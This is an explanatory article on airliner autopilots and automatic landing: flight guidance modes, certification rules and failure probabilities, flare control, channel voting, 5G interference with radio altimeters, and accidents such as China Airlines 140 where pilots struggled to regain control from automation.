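# Limits on Autopilots and Automatic Landing in Airliners: Pilot Authority, Terrain and Emergencies

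## What does an airliner's autopilot do, and who commands it?

An autopilot automatically moves an aircraft's control surfaces so that the aircraft follows a path its pilots have chosen. On an airliner it typically controls pitch (the nose moving up or down), roll (the wings banking) and yaw (the nose swinging left or right). It works with a flight director, which shows steering cues on the pilots' displays for them to follow when flying by hand, and autothrust, which controls engine power. Together, the three form the flight guidance system.

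The main purpose of a flight guidance system is to help the crew with "basic control and tactical guidance of the airplane", according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to meet the agency's rules. The system can also reduce the pilots' workload, or hold a path more accurately in airspace that requires it, such as where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing.

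The flight management computer stores the route, calculates a path and speeds along it, and sends steering commands to the guidance system. The FAA counts that connection as part of the guidance system, but not the route planning. A guidance system that is working correctly will therefore fly accurately towards the wrong waypoint if someone enters it.

### One flight, mode by mode

At any moment the guidance system works in one or more modes, which are defined tasks such as holding an altitude or following a landing beam. Pilots choose modes with buttons on a panel in front of them and set targets (a heading, a speed, an altitude) with knobs beside the buttons. A mode can be active, meaning it is steering the aircraft now, or armed, meaning it will become active once some condition is met.

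Before an hour's flight between two cities, the crew load the route into the flight management computer and set the first altitude that air traffic control has cleared them to, say 10,000 feet. On the runway, autothrust in takeoff mode brings the engines up to the selected thrust. The pilot lifts the aircraft off by hand, following the flight director. Its cues guide the pilot to a pitch attitude that gives a safe climb speed, normally at least 10 knots above the minimum safe speed for takeoff.

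Once the aircraft has passed the minimum height for autopilot use, a pilot presses a single switch that engages it in pitch and roll together. The autopilot takes up the modes the flight director was already using, so the path does not change. If the flight director is off, the autopilot starts in a basic mode, such as one that levels the wings and holds the current heading.

The crew now select lateral navigation, the mode that follows the route from the flight management computer. If the aircraft is still off the route, the mode arms, then engages when the aircraft can join the route smoothly. When a controller then asks for a different heading, the pilot switches to heading select and turns the knob. The aircraft must turn in the same direction as the knob, even if turning the other way would be shorter.

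In a flight level change climb, autothrust sets climb power and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb, and the speed depends on the engines. If the pilot selects a rate the engines cannot sustain, the aircraft may lose speed. The FAA asks designers to consider this risk. It also advises against designs that let the autopilot and autothrust both be set to control speed at the same time.

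Near 10,000 feet the system automatically switches to altitude capture, levels the aircraft off, and then changes to altitude hold. Autothrust switches to holding the speed. For the descent, the crew lower the selected altitude and choose vertical navigation, which follows the descent path from the flight management computer. Until final approach, the aircraft should not descend through the altitude the pilots have set on the panel, even if the computed path goes lower.

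For the landing, the crew arm the autopilot's approach mode. The autopilot then picks up and follows two radio beams from the instrument landing system, one marking the runway's centreline and the other the descent angle. A pilot usually then disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand, although many airliners can also land automatically. If a vehicle strays onto the runway, the pilot selects go-around, and the aircraft stops descending and climbs away, even if the altitude selected on the control panel is now below it.

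All of this depends on the crew knowing which mode is active. The *Flight guidance system* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires these systems to show the current mode, any armed modes and automatic changes between them. Switch position does not count as an indication, because a pilot may have pressed a button without the mode engaging. Manufacturers therefore show active and armed modes in different places and colours, and may box or flash a new mode for about ten seconds.

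This only partly solves the problem. The FAA acknowledges that mode displays alone have sometimes failed to make busy crews aware of a change, and that pilots have confused the speed and heading knobs. Monitoring the system is therefore part of the pilots' job. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) treats planning, executing and assuring the aircraft's path and energy as one task, which includes flying by hand, managing the automation and monitoring both.

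### The autopilot and the flight controls

The flight control system remains in place when a pilot switches the autopilot off. On older designs, cables, rods and hydraulic power connect the pilot's controls to the surfaces on the wings and tail. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to flight control computers, which command the surfaces.

The flight management computer supplies a path, the autopilot works out the pitch and bank needed to follow it, and the flight control computers move the control surfaces to achieve them. In manual flight, the pilot takes over from the flight management computer and the autopilot, but the flight control computers keep working. Some of these computers also resist or block commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speed, attitude, load and angle of attack within which it is designed to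 fly.

For certification, the FAA treats any part that stays connected to the primary flight controls when the autopilot is not in use as part of the flight controls, not the autopilot. Autopilots fall under the flight guidance rule, which requires a quick disengagement control for each pilot. The flight control rule, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rewrote, has no such requirement. This makes sense, because pilots of a fly-by-wire aircraft would have little or no means of flying it without the flight control system. The rule instead requires the controls to keep responding appropriately to commands in any attitude, without hindering a recovery. The crew must also get an alert when the system enters a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles.

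Protection against flying too slowly or too fast may be in the guidance system, the flight control computers or both. Where both have it, the FAA wants the guidance system's limits to be at or inside those of the flight controls. It can be hard for a pilot to tell which system is limiting the aircraft's speed, and pressing the disconnect button removes only the autopilot's protection.

In control wheel steering, a mode on some aircraft, the pilot moves the wheel and the autopilot's motors move the control surfaces. The FAA still regards the pilot as the one in control, because no automatic steering commands are involved. Whoever commands the path is in control, even when the autopilot's hardware carries out the command.

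### The pilot in command

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes one person on each flight, the pilot in command, directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares this to the authority of ships' captains in the days of sail. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also give the pilot command of the crew, "without limitation", and responsibility for the safety of passengers, cargo and aircraft.

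These rules establish who makes decisions and who is responsible for them, but not how a control surface will respond. The emergency power covers operating rules, so a captain can lawfully ignore an assigned altitude in an emergency. The design of the flight controls falls under separate certification rules and was fixed years before the flight, so the captain cannot rewrite the software in a flight control computer.

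### Three kinds of limit

Some limits on an autopilot set the conditions in which a function may be used, others set how much authority it has over the controls, and others determine who can stop it.

**Conditions of use.** The FAA groups the conditions a guidance system will meet by how ordinary they are:

- Normal conditions include light or moderate turbulence and most icing.
- Rare normal conditions are harsh but involve no fault, such as windshear, severe turbulence, or ice that builds up more on one side than the other.
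- Non-normal conditions usually follow a failure, such as a dead engine or the loss of a hydraulic system.

The autopilot does not have to switch off in difficult conditions, and it may help the crew. But if the manufacturer finds conditions in which the system is unsafe, it should put a limitation in the flight manual. A typical one is a minimum use height. The autopilot may normally fly well below that height, at 100 feet for example, but a probable failure there could push the aircraft too far off its path before the pilot corrected it.

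**Authority over the controls.** Authority means how far, how fast and how often a system may move a control. It is restricted by the strength of the motor, the setting of a slipping clutch and limits in software. Most autopilots also limit the pitch and bank angles they command. Restricting authority limits the harm a fault can do. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids an autopilot from causing hazardous loads or hazardous deviations from the flight path, even after a malfunction, assuming the pilot starts to correct within a reasonable time.

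The autopilot's corrections can hide a growing problem from the crew. If ice collects on one wing, for example, the aircraft tends to roll. The autopilot holds it level with a steady control input that grows as the ice does, while the crew see an aircraft flying straight. When the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority and disengages, the pilots suddenly have to control a rolling aircraft. The FAA reports that situations like this have ended in loss of control. Its remedy is a warning before the autopilot disengages, which it calls "bark before bite".

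A pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button, or override it by applying force to the controls without switching it off first. The autopilot can also disengage by itself, for example after a fault. A complete description of any automatic function has to include which of these are possible and what state the aircraft is in afterwards.

### How bad, and how often

No limit prevents every failure, so regulators require failures with worse consequences to be less likely. They use the term "failure condition" for the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, whatever combination of faults produced it. The table combines the scale in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) with examples, mostly from the agency's guidance on flight guidance systems.

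| Failure condition | Typical effect | Example | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort in the cabin | A routine change of flight plan | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | A deviation and recovery that may injure passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | A stall, even if the crew recover | About 1 in 10 million |
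| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A deviation that the crew cannot correct before hitting terrain | About 1 in a billion |

Conditions in the category below minor have no effect on safety and no probability requirement. For minor conditions, the probability figure is only a reference, and manufacturers do not have to calculate it. Catastrophic conditions must have a low probability and, under the same rule, no single failure may cause them, however unlikely that failure is.

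The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a calculation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim was less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If we assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the allowance equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

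The ceiling applies to each catastrophic condition separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, builds up 90 million hours. A condition exactly at the ceiling would be expected 0.09 times in the life of that fleet, so it would probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would produce about nine accidents. The FAA treats the figures as guidelines that support engineering judgement, and meeting them does not by itself prove that a design complies.

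### Two common beliefs

An airliner's flight control computers keep working after the autopilot is off, which complicates the common belief that automation can never overrule the pilot. The law on command and the autopilot's disconnect button both seem to support that belief.

An engaged autopilot does not necessarily avoid terrain, although people commonly believe it does. Whether it responds to a mountain ahead depends on what information it receives and how its active mode uses it. Airliners carry terrain warning systems, which compare the aircraft's position and path with the ground and alert the crew. The FAA cautions designers about letting pilots select a climb or descent mode before setting a target altitude, because an unchecked descent could end in controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a sound aircraft into the ground.

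## How does an automatic landing work, and when is it allowed?

An automatic landing, or autoland, continues the approach mode to the runway. The autopilot follows the same two radio beams, then raises the nose, touches down and, on many aircraft, steers along the centreline while the pilots supervise. Airlines need it mainly in fog, when a crew may not see the runway in time to land by hand.

British and French engineers brought autoland to airliners in the 1960s, when fog regularly closed airports in northern Europe. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a British government research group founded in 1945, had already worked out much of the method, including how to control the last few feet of descent with a radio altimeter. Radio beams were too unsteady near the ground to guide a landing, so the unit at first steered its test aircraft by the magnetic field of cables on either side of the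 approach. On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident, arriving in London from Paris, made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight.

The Trident had three parallel autopilot channels, so that it could lose one and still land automatically. The French system for the Sud Aviation Caravelle was simpler and handed control to the pilot after a failure. It was also quicker to approve. France cleared the Caravelle for landings in the lowest visibility at the end of 1968, and Britain cleared the Trident in 1972. Airliners still use both kinds of system.

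### From the beams to the runway

The centreline beam comes from the localizer, a transmitter beyond the far end of the runway. The descent beam, usually set at about three degrees, comes from the glide slope transmitter beside the touchdown area. Each transmitter sends two overlapping signals that carry different tones. The aircraft's receiver picks up both tones equally on the correct path, so a difference in their strength gives the autopilot the direction and size of any error.

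A typical automatic landing then runs as follows:

1. Several miles from the airport, the autopilot uses the localizer receiver to turn the aircraft onto the runway's centreline.
2. When the glide slope receiver shows that the aircraft has reached the descent path, the autopilot starts down. Autothrust holds the approach speed, using the airspeed sensors.
3. At a set height on the radio altimeter, often about 1,500 feet, the system tests its own channels and displays the result, for example "LAND 3" if all three are working.
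4. In a crosswind, the aircraft approaches with its nose pointing partly into the wind. Shortly before touchdown, the autopilot uses heading and inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, to line it up with the runway.
5. At about 50 feet on the radio altimeter, the autopilot begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent. Autothrust reduces the engines to idle.
6. Sensors on the landing gear detect touchdown, and the autopilot lowers the nosewheel. It steers along the localizer beam with the rudder and, on some aircraft, the nosewheel, while automatic brakes slow the aircraft. At about 30 knots, the pilots take over to taxi.

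The current US standard for these systems is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued in May 2026 to replace a standard from 1999. From 300 feet down to touchdown, the aircraft must stay within 25 microamps of the localizer beam 95% of the time, which is a sixth of the deviation that moves the pilots' pointer to the end of its scale. Airspeed must stay within 5 knots of the target, apart from brief gusts.

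Below 1,000 feet on final approach, the heading and altitude knobs no longer affect the path. While the autopilot is engaged, the FAA allows only one change, an automatic go-around. To do anything else, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

### The flare in numbers

A simple way to control the flare is to make the descent rate proportional to height, so that the aircraft descends more slowly as it gets lower:

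descent rate = *h* / *T*

Here *h* is the height of the wheels above the runway and *T* is a fixed time in seconds. An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers 236 feet every second, and on a three-degree path it descends 12.4 feet per second. If the flare starts at 50 feet, *T* must be about 4 seconds for the descent to continue smoothly. The descent rate is then 6.2 feet per second at 25 feet and 2.5 at 10 feet.

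Under this law, the aircraft never quite lands. It is at 18 feet after 4 seconds and at 7 feet after 8 seconds. After 16 seconds it is still almost a foot up, and has flown nearly 3,800 feet. Designers can solve this by aiming the curve at a point below the runway surface:

descent rate = (*h* + 12) / 5

The aircraft still starts the flare descending at 12.4 feet per second, but its descent rate is now 7.4 at 25 feet, 4.4 at 10 feet and 2.4 at touchdown, which is gentle. The flare takes 5 × ln(62/12), or 8.2 seconds, and covers about 1,940 feet. A tailwind of 10 knots would carry the aircraft roughly 140 feet further in that time.

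The result depends heavily on the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. If it reads 10 feet too high, the aircraft in this example touches down at 4.4 feet per second instead of 2.4, which is firm but safe. If it reads 10 feet too low, the flare starts early and the aircraft almost stops descending near the runway. It then floats for 17 seconds and lands about 3,900 feet past the start of the runway. Real systems reduce such errors by combining the radio altimeter with inertial sensors and comparing several altimeters.

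A radio altimeter also measures height only above the ground directly below. Some runways sit on hilltops, and the ground before them rises at 12.5%. At 236 feet per second, the measured height of an aircraft crossing that slope falls by about 42 feet per second, although the aircraft is descending at only 12. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in its *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), both say manufacturers should examine this profile, along with a runway behind a 20-foot sea wall. Airports with more difficult ground may need a separate evaluation for each aircraft type.

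### Categories, decision height and alert height

Regulators divide these approaches into three categories, according to how low the aircraft may descend before the pilots must see the runway or its lights, and the minimum runway visual range required. Runway visual range is the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights.

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
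|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | Usually at least 1,800 feet |
| II | Below 200 feet, but not below 100 feet (the FAA's upper limit is 150 feet) | At least 1,000 feet |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Can be below 1,000 feet |

The categories describe weather limits and don't specify whether the pilot or the autopilot lands the aircraft. A crew can make an automatic landing on a clear day, and some aircraft are approved for Category III landings that the pilot flies by hand, following guidance on a transparent head-up display.

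At the decision height, the pilot must go around unless they have the required view. They need to see the lights or markings for long enough to judge where the aircraft is and how it is moving relative to the intended path.

Alert height applies to fail-operational systems, which can complete the landing after a single failure. It is based on the aircraft's equipment instead of the view outside. The crew abandon the approach if part of the redundant equipment fails above the alert height, but continue the landing if it fails below, because the remaining equipment is enough for the few seconds left. The FAA requires the system to suppress alerts below this height if the failure only reduces it from fail-operational to fail-passive, because an alert could distract the crew or prompt an unnecessary go-around.

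An FAA approval form (2017) lists Category III decision heights of 50 and 30 feet, and alert heights of 200, 100 and 50 feet. The visual range at the touchdown end of the runway can be as low as 300 feet, which an aircraft at 140 knots covers in 1.3 seconds. In the flare example above, a pilot with a decision height of 50 feet has about eight seconds from that height until touchdown.

### What happens when a channel fails

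Suppose three autopilot channels each calculate how far to move the elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. Channel A calculates 2.0 degrees nose-up, and B calculates 2.1. Channel C has a fault and calculates 7.0. A voting system that takes the middle value commands 2.1 degrees, so the path hardly changes. The average, 3.7 degrees, would raise the nose too far. If C's values continue to differ from the others, the system disconnects C and lands using A and B, which makes it a fail-operational system.

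Suppose B now fails as well and calculates 6.0 degrees, while A still calculates 2.0. The system can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which one. The safe response is to disconnect both, leave the aircraft in trim and sound a warning. An aircraft that starts with only two channels would do this after its first failure, which makes it fail-passive. With one unmonitored channel, the wrong command would go straight to the elevator.

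Redundancy works well here partly because the landing is so short. The descent from 200 feet to touchdown takes about 20 seconds. If a channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours, it has about a one in 1.8 million chance of failing in those 20 seconds. If failures are independent, the chance that two of the three channels fail is about one in a trillion. But if one channel has already failed without anyone noticing, the chance of losing one of the other two is about one in 900,000. The system therefore tests itself before landing, and manufacturers must account for hidden faults that predate the final descent.

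The FAA requires a fail-operational system to have no more than a one in 10 million chance per landing of failing completely below 200 feet if the crew get a warning, and no more than one in a billion if they do not. For a fail-passive system, failures that force a go-around below 100 feet should typically occur on fewer than one approach in 1,000. This higher rate is acceptable because the pilots can still fly the aircraft away safely.

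A manufacturer can combine a fail-passive autoland with a fail-passive head-up display to make a fail-operational system, but it has to show that a pilot can take over and land safely using the display, even with no view outside.

Voting only protects against faults that make the channels' outputs differ. If all three channels receive the same distorted radio beam, their outputs will match but guide the aircraft along the wrong path.

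### Conditions for an automatic landing

The runway needs a landing system that is accurate enough. For Category III, it must be the highest grade of instrument landing system or an equivalent satellite-based system. In the satellite-based system, a ground station broadcasts the path the aircraft should fly and corrections to satellite positioning. The crew must not be able to change the data that define this path. Low-visibility landings also require suitable runway lighting and instruments that measure visual range.

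The airport has to keep the radio beams clear because aircraft and vehicles near the transmitters can reflect the signals and bend the beams. In fog, controllers hold waiting aircraft further back from the runway and leave more space between arrivals. These precautions reduce the number of aircraft the airport can handle, so airports usually do not take them in good weather. A crew practising an automatic landing on a clear day may therefore have a less reliable beam than a crew landing in fog, and needs to watch for sudden deviations and be ready to take over.

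Wind limits depend on the aircraft. Manufacturers typically test automatic landings in headwinds of at least 25 knots, crosswinds of at least 15 knots and tailwinds of at least 10 knots. For low-visibility landings, the flight manual lists the wind values used in the safety analysis as limitations. An automatic landing with an engine out needs a separate demonstration, including in crosswinds of at least 10 knots from each side.

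Finally, the aircraft, the airline and the crew all need approval. The flight manual must state that certification does not authorise an airline to fly Category III approaches. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO) for Takeoff, Landing* (2018) covers how airlines obtain and keep that authorisation. Under a US rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*, airlines may fly Category II and III approaches only as their operations specifications allow. Pilots also need training for these landings.

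### How accurate must the landing be?

The FAA and EASA use almost identical limits. The middle column below gives the highest acceptable probability per landing when wind, weight and other conditions vary as they would in service. EASA also sets a limit for when one condition is at its worst, such as the strongest permitted crosswind.

| Outcome | Conditions vary normally (FAA and EASA) | One condition at its worst (EASA) |
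|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 feet past the start of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in a million (beyond 2,700 feet) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 3,000 feet) |
| Outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown exceeding the structural load limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wingtip, engine or propeller touching the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

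On a standard runway 150 feet wide, wheels 70 feet from the centreline are 5 feet from the edge. The FAA applies the same 70-foot limit during the rollout, again with a one-in-a-million probability of exceeding it. These probability limits are less strict than the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures because most of these outcomes would not cause a crash. For example, an aircraft that touches down at 2,800 feet usually has plenty of runway left.

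No manufacturer can fly enough test landings to prove such small probabilities directly. A hundred landings without a problem show, with 95% confidence, only that problems occur less than about 3% of the time. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million landings without a problem. Manufacturers therefore simulate large numbers of landings, each with a different combination of weight, balance, flap setting, wind, turbulence, beam error and equipment tolerance.

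Engineers use the flight tests to check that the simulation is realistic. According to EASA, test programmes have typically included about 100 landings. Engineers compare the recorded path, speed and touchdown point with the simulation's predictions. They also try individual landings at 5 knots below and 10 knots above the normal approach speed.

Test crews can't control the wind, so both agencies accept a simulation if the crew complete at least four landings in winds of at least 80% of the intended limit, subject to further conditions. For a 15-knot crosswind limit, that means at least 12 knots. Simulation can also extend approval to higher airports. Successful test landings at 5,000 feet above sea level can support approval up to 8,000 feet, but simulation allows no further extension at 11,000 feet or above.

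The evidence therefore depends on how well the simulation represents rare conditions, including ones the test aircraft never met. The FAA requires each automatic landing to be at least as safe as an ordinary landing by a pilot who can see the runway, and manufacturers can't justify a lower standard by arguing that automatic landings are uncommon.

An automatic landing may also need a longer runway than a manual one. EASA's method takes the average touchdown point, adds three standard deviations and increases the total by 15%. If the average is 1,500 feet past the start of the runway and the standard deviation is 200 feet, the calculation allows 2,415 feet before braking begins. The method also adds 15% to the braking distance. If the total is longer than for a manual landing, the flight manual must give the longer distance.

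### Who decides, and what if the signal is lost?

The pilots decide whether to use autoland and when to go around. A conventional autoland system does not choose another airport or check whether the runway is clear. Some experimental systems locate the runway with cameras, and emergency autoland on smaller aircraft can choose an airport itself, but neither is part of a normal airliner landing.

If the aircraft loses a beam, its receiver marks the signal as invalid and the crew get an alert. On Airbus airliners below 200 feet, a red light in front of each pilot comes on if the localizer signal disappears, the aircraft strays too far from the beams or both autopilots disconnect. The crew then go around unless they can see well enough to land by hand. Inertial sensors can help hold the aircraft steady for the few seconds this takes. The FAA does not require an alert for straying from the beam,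 but accepts systems that follow the European standard, which requires the alert within one second.

A go-around must be possible from any point before touchdown, without exceptional skill or strength. If a pilot starts one very close to the ground, the wheels may briefly touch the runway before the aircraft climbs, so manufacturers have to show that this is safe. The FAA says that accidentally selecting go-around after touchdown should not prevent a safe rollout. Designers can meet this by disabling the go-around switches once the aircraft is on the ground.

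### Turkish Airlines 1951 and Singapore Airlines 327

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with the autopilot and autothrust engaged. At about 1,950 feet, the left radio altimeter showed minus 8 feet. The autothrust used that reading without checking it against the right-hand altimeter, so it switched to flare mode and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working, and continued to follow the glide slope, raising the nose as the aircraft slowed.

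The aircraft had joined the glide slope from above, so low power seemed normal at first. The crew did not notice in time that the speed was falling too far. At about 460 feet, the stall warning activated. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but when the captain took over, the autothrust moved them back to idle. The aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board also found that the crew should have gone around earlier, because the approach was not stable by 1,000 feet.

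The accident involved one of the functions used in automatic landing, although this was not an automatic landing. Closing the throttles is correct a few feet above the runway but dangerous at almost 2,000 feet, and the autothrust had only one source of height information. Altimeter faults have continued. In November 2026, the FAA ordered new radio altimeter cables for certain Boeing 787s after reports of unreliable readings during approach and landing, according to EconoTimes' *FAA requires cable replacements on certain Boeing 787 aircraft*.

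Before the accident at Munich on 3 November 2011, the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 chose to make an automatic landing. Because the weather was good enough for a Category I approach, the airport was not protecting the beams as it would for Category III. A regional jet took off ahead of the 777 and flew over the localizer antenna, distorting the beam just as the 777 was about to land. The autopilot followed the distorted signal and banked left.

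The aircraft touched down and ran off the left side of the runway. The captain pressed the go-around switch, but it had no effect because the wheels were already on the ground. The aircraft then turned back, crossed the runway and stopped on the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt. The missing protection was the extra spacing between aircraft. More autopilot channels would not have helped, because they would all have received the same distorted beam.

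### Radio altimeter interference

Mobile phone networks are a newer threat to the height readings that autoland needs. Radio altimeters take these readings by detecting a very weak signal reflected from the ground, at frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. In 2020, US regulators opened the nearby band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to powerful 5G transmitters, which can drown out the reflection or cause a false reading.

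The FAA has restricted aircraft with altimeters vulnerable to 5G interference since 2021. Its latest order for airliners, *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026), took effect on 1 July, when Canada relaxed its limits on 5G transmitters near airports. The order bans these aircraft from making automatic landings and Category II and III approaches in Canadian airspace. The agency is most concerned about errors close to the ground, such as during the flare, that neither the automation nor the pilot detects. Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Proposes New 5G-Related Restrictions for Helicopters in Canada* that in October 2026 the FAA proposed similar restrictions for helicopters there.

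US regulators plan to open more frequencies, up to 4.14 gigahertz, from 31 December 2030. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a rule signed in July, gives airlines flying in the 48 contiguous states until 30 December 2030 to have altimeters that can withstand the stronger interference. Most other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. The FAA estimates the total cost at $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion, and the companies that buy the new frequencies will pay most of it through rebates to US operators.

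Some of the existing protection against 5G interference is temporary, because phone companies have voluntarily limited their signals only until 1 January 2028. The FAA says the altimeters now in aircraft could not withstand transmissions at the full power the original 5G rules allow. One member of the public told the FAA that the rule might be unnecessary, because existing restrictions had prevented any widespread interference or unsafe behaviour.

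## Can pilots always take control back from the autopilot?

Pilots can almost always disconnect an airliner's autopilot, usually by pressing a button with their thumb. The aircraft may then be hard to fly, because the autopilot can leave it badly out of trim. Some crews have also been wrong about whether the autopilot was on.

### What the rule requires

The current US rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires each pilot's quick disengagement control for the autopilot to be on the control wheel or its equivalent, and the one for the autothrust to be on the thrust levers. Under FAA guidance, pilots should also be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without changing their grip.

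When the autopilot disengages for any reason, both pilots must get a warning they can see and hear, distinct from every other cockpit warning. The sound should continue until a pilot silences it, for example by pressing the disengagement button again. Loss of autothrust requires only a caution, which is less urgent.

The rule also limits the jolt when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions, the jolt may cause no more than slight extra work for the crew or some discomfort in the cabin. In severe turbulence or after an engine failure, the rule allows a stronger jolt, even one that causes non-fatal injuries, but the pilots must be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

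The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot pushes against it. The same applies to autothrust, which pilots must be able to overpower without excessive force. An Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti in September 1993 showed why. The automatic system started a go-around, and the pilot held the thrust levers back by hand to continue the landing, but one lever slipped from his grip and moved to full forward thrust. With the other engines in reverse, the aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon. Four people had minor injuries.

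The European equivalent is CS 25.1329, which EASA proposed in *NPA No 18-2006* (2006) to align its requirements with the American ones.

### Pushing against the autopilot

According to the FAA, a pilot may override an engaged autopilot suddenly, to avoid another aircraft, or press gently on the controls for some time to "assist" it.

Under FAA guidance, the autopilot should disengage when a pilot pushes hard enough to show an intention to overpower it. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds of force on the control column or wheel is enough outside the approach. A gentle bump to the column as a pilot gets into the seat should not disconnect the autopilot. The FAA has accepted higher forces on some aircraft during approach, landing and go-around to reduce unwanted disconnections, which near the ground would leave a crew only seconds to notice and take over.

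The force needed to disconnect the autopilot may differ from the force needed to move the elevator. A pilot may therefore be able to change the aircraft's path while the autopilot is still on, which makes the trim system important.

Many airliners control pitch with two surfaces on the tail. The elevator makes quick changes and is hinged to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that tilts slowly as a whole. If the elevator has to stay deflected, the trim system tilts the stabiliser until the elevator can return to neutral. The autopilot makes this adjustment automatically.

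Suppose the autopilot is holding 4,000 feet and a pilot pushes the column forward, too lightly to disconnect it:

1. The elevator moves, the nose drops and the aircraft descends.
2. The autopilot responds to the altitude error by tilting the stabiliser to raise the nose.
3. The pilot pushes harder to keep descending, and the stabiliser tilts further.

While the two surfaces balance, the flight path can look normal. If the pilot lets go, or the elevator reaches its limit, the nose rises sharply. Automatic trim should therefore not oppose the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion when the autopilot disengages. To check this, test pilots push on the controls with less force than would disconnect the autopilot and watch the trim. If an autopilot does not disconnect automatically, they override it for an extended period, then press the disconnect button and assess the jolt.

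### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya, Japan, at night with 271 people on board. The first officer had disconnected both autopilots and was flying by hand. The table draws on the official Japanese investigation, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), and on a later account, the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*.

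| Local time | Altitude (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 | The first officer accidentally triggers the go-around lever, just below the thrust lever knob. Thrust increases and the flight director changes to go-around mode. |
| 20:14:10 | 1,040 | The aircraft levels off above the glide slope. The captain points out the mistake and tells the first officer to disengage the mode. |
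| 20:14:18 | 1,040 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which also enter go-around mode. The first officer is still pushing the column forward. The stabiliser starts to move from 5.3 degrees nose-up. |
| About 20:14:37 | 880 | The stabiliser reaches 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. |
| 20:14:49 | 700 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots, but says he still cannot push the nose down. The stabiliser stays where it is. |
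| 20:14:57 | 570 | The angle of attack triggers an automatic protection that applies full thrust. The engines are below the wings, so this pushes the nose up further. |
| 20:15:03 | 510 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward. The aircraft climbs anyway. |
| 20:15:11 | Climbing | The captain abandons the landing and adds thrust. The stabiliser begins to move back, but the climb steepens. |
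| 20:15:25 | Climbing | The stall warning sounds. The nose soon reaches almost 53 degrees above the horizon. |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 | The stalled aircraft begins to fall. |
| 20:15:45 | Ground | The aircraft crashes beside the runway. The accident kills 264 people, and seven survive with serious injuries. |

The captain noticed the go-around mode and mentioned it twice more, but the crew failed to cancel it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the crew had probably pressed only the button for land mode, which follows the radio beams to the runway. On this aircraft, that button could not cancel go-around mode. The crew first had to select a different mode for both the lateral and the vertical path. According to the FAA's account, the first officer engaged the autopilots, but the Japanese investigators could not determine who did.

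The stabiliser moved 7 degrees in about 18 seconds. At that rate, it would have moved about 2 degrees if the crew had disconnected the autopilots after five seconds instead of 31. The stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevator, so even pushing the control column fully forward could not hold the nose down once the thrust rose. Disconnecting the autopilots gave the pilots command of the controls but did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position.

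The first officer pressed the electric trim switch three times while the autopilots were on. The switch had no effect because the design blocked it whenever the autopilot was flying the aircraft. Turning the large trim wheel by hand would have overridden the automatic trim.

A push of 15 kilograms (33 pounds) would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes but not, according to the FAA, in land or go-around mode. In those two modes, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's elevator commands, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser however hard the pilot pushed. Airbus intended this override to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot, but its manual warned that using the override could leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim.

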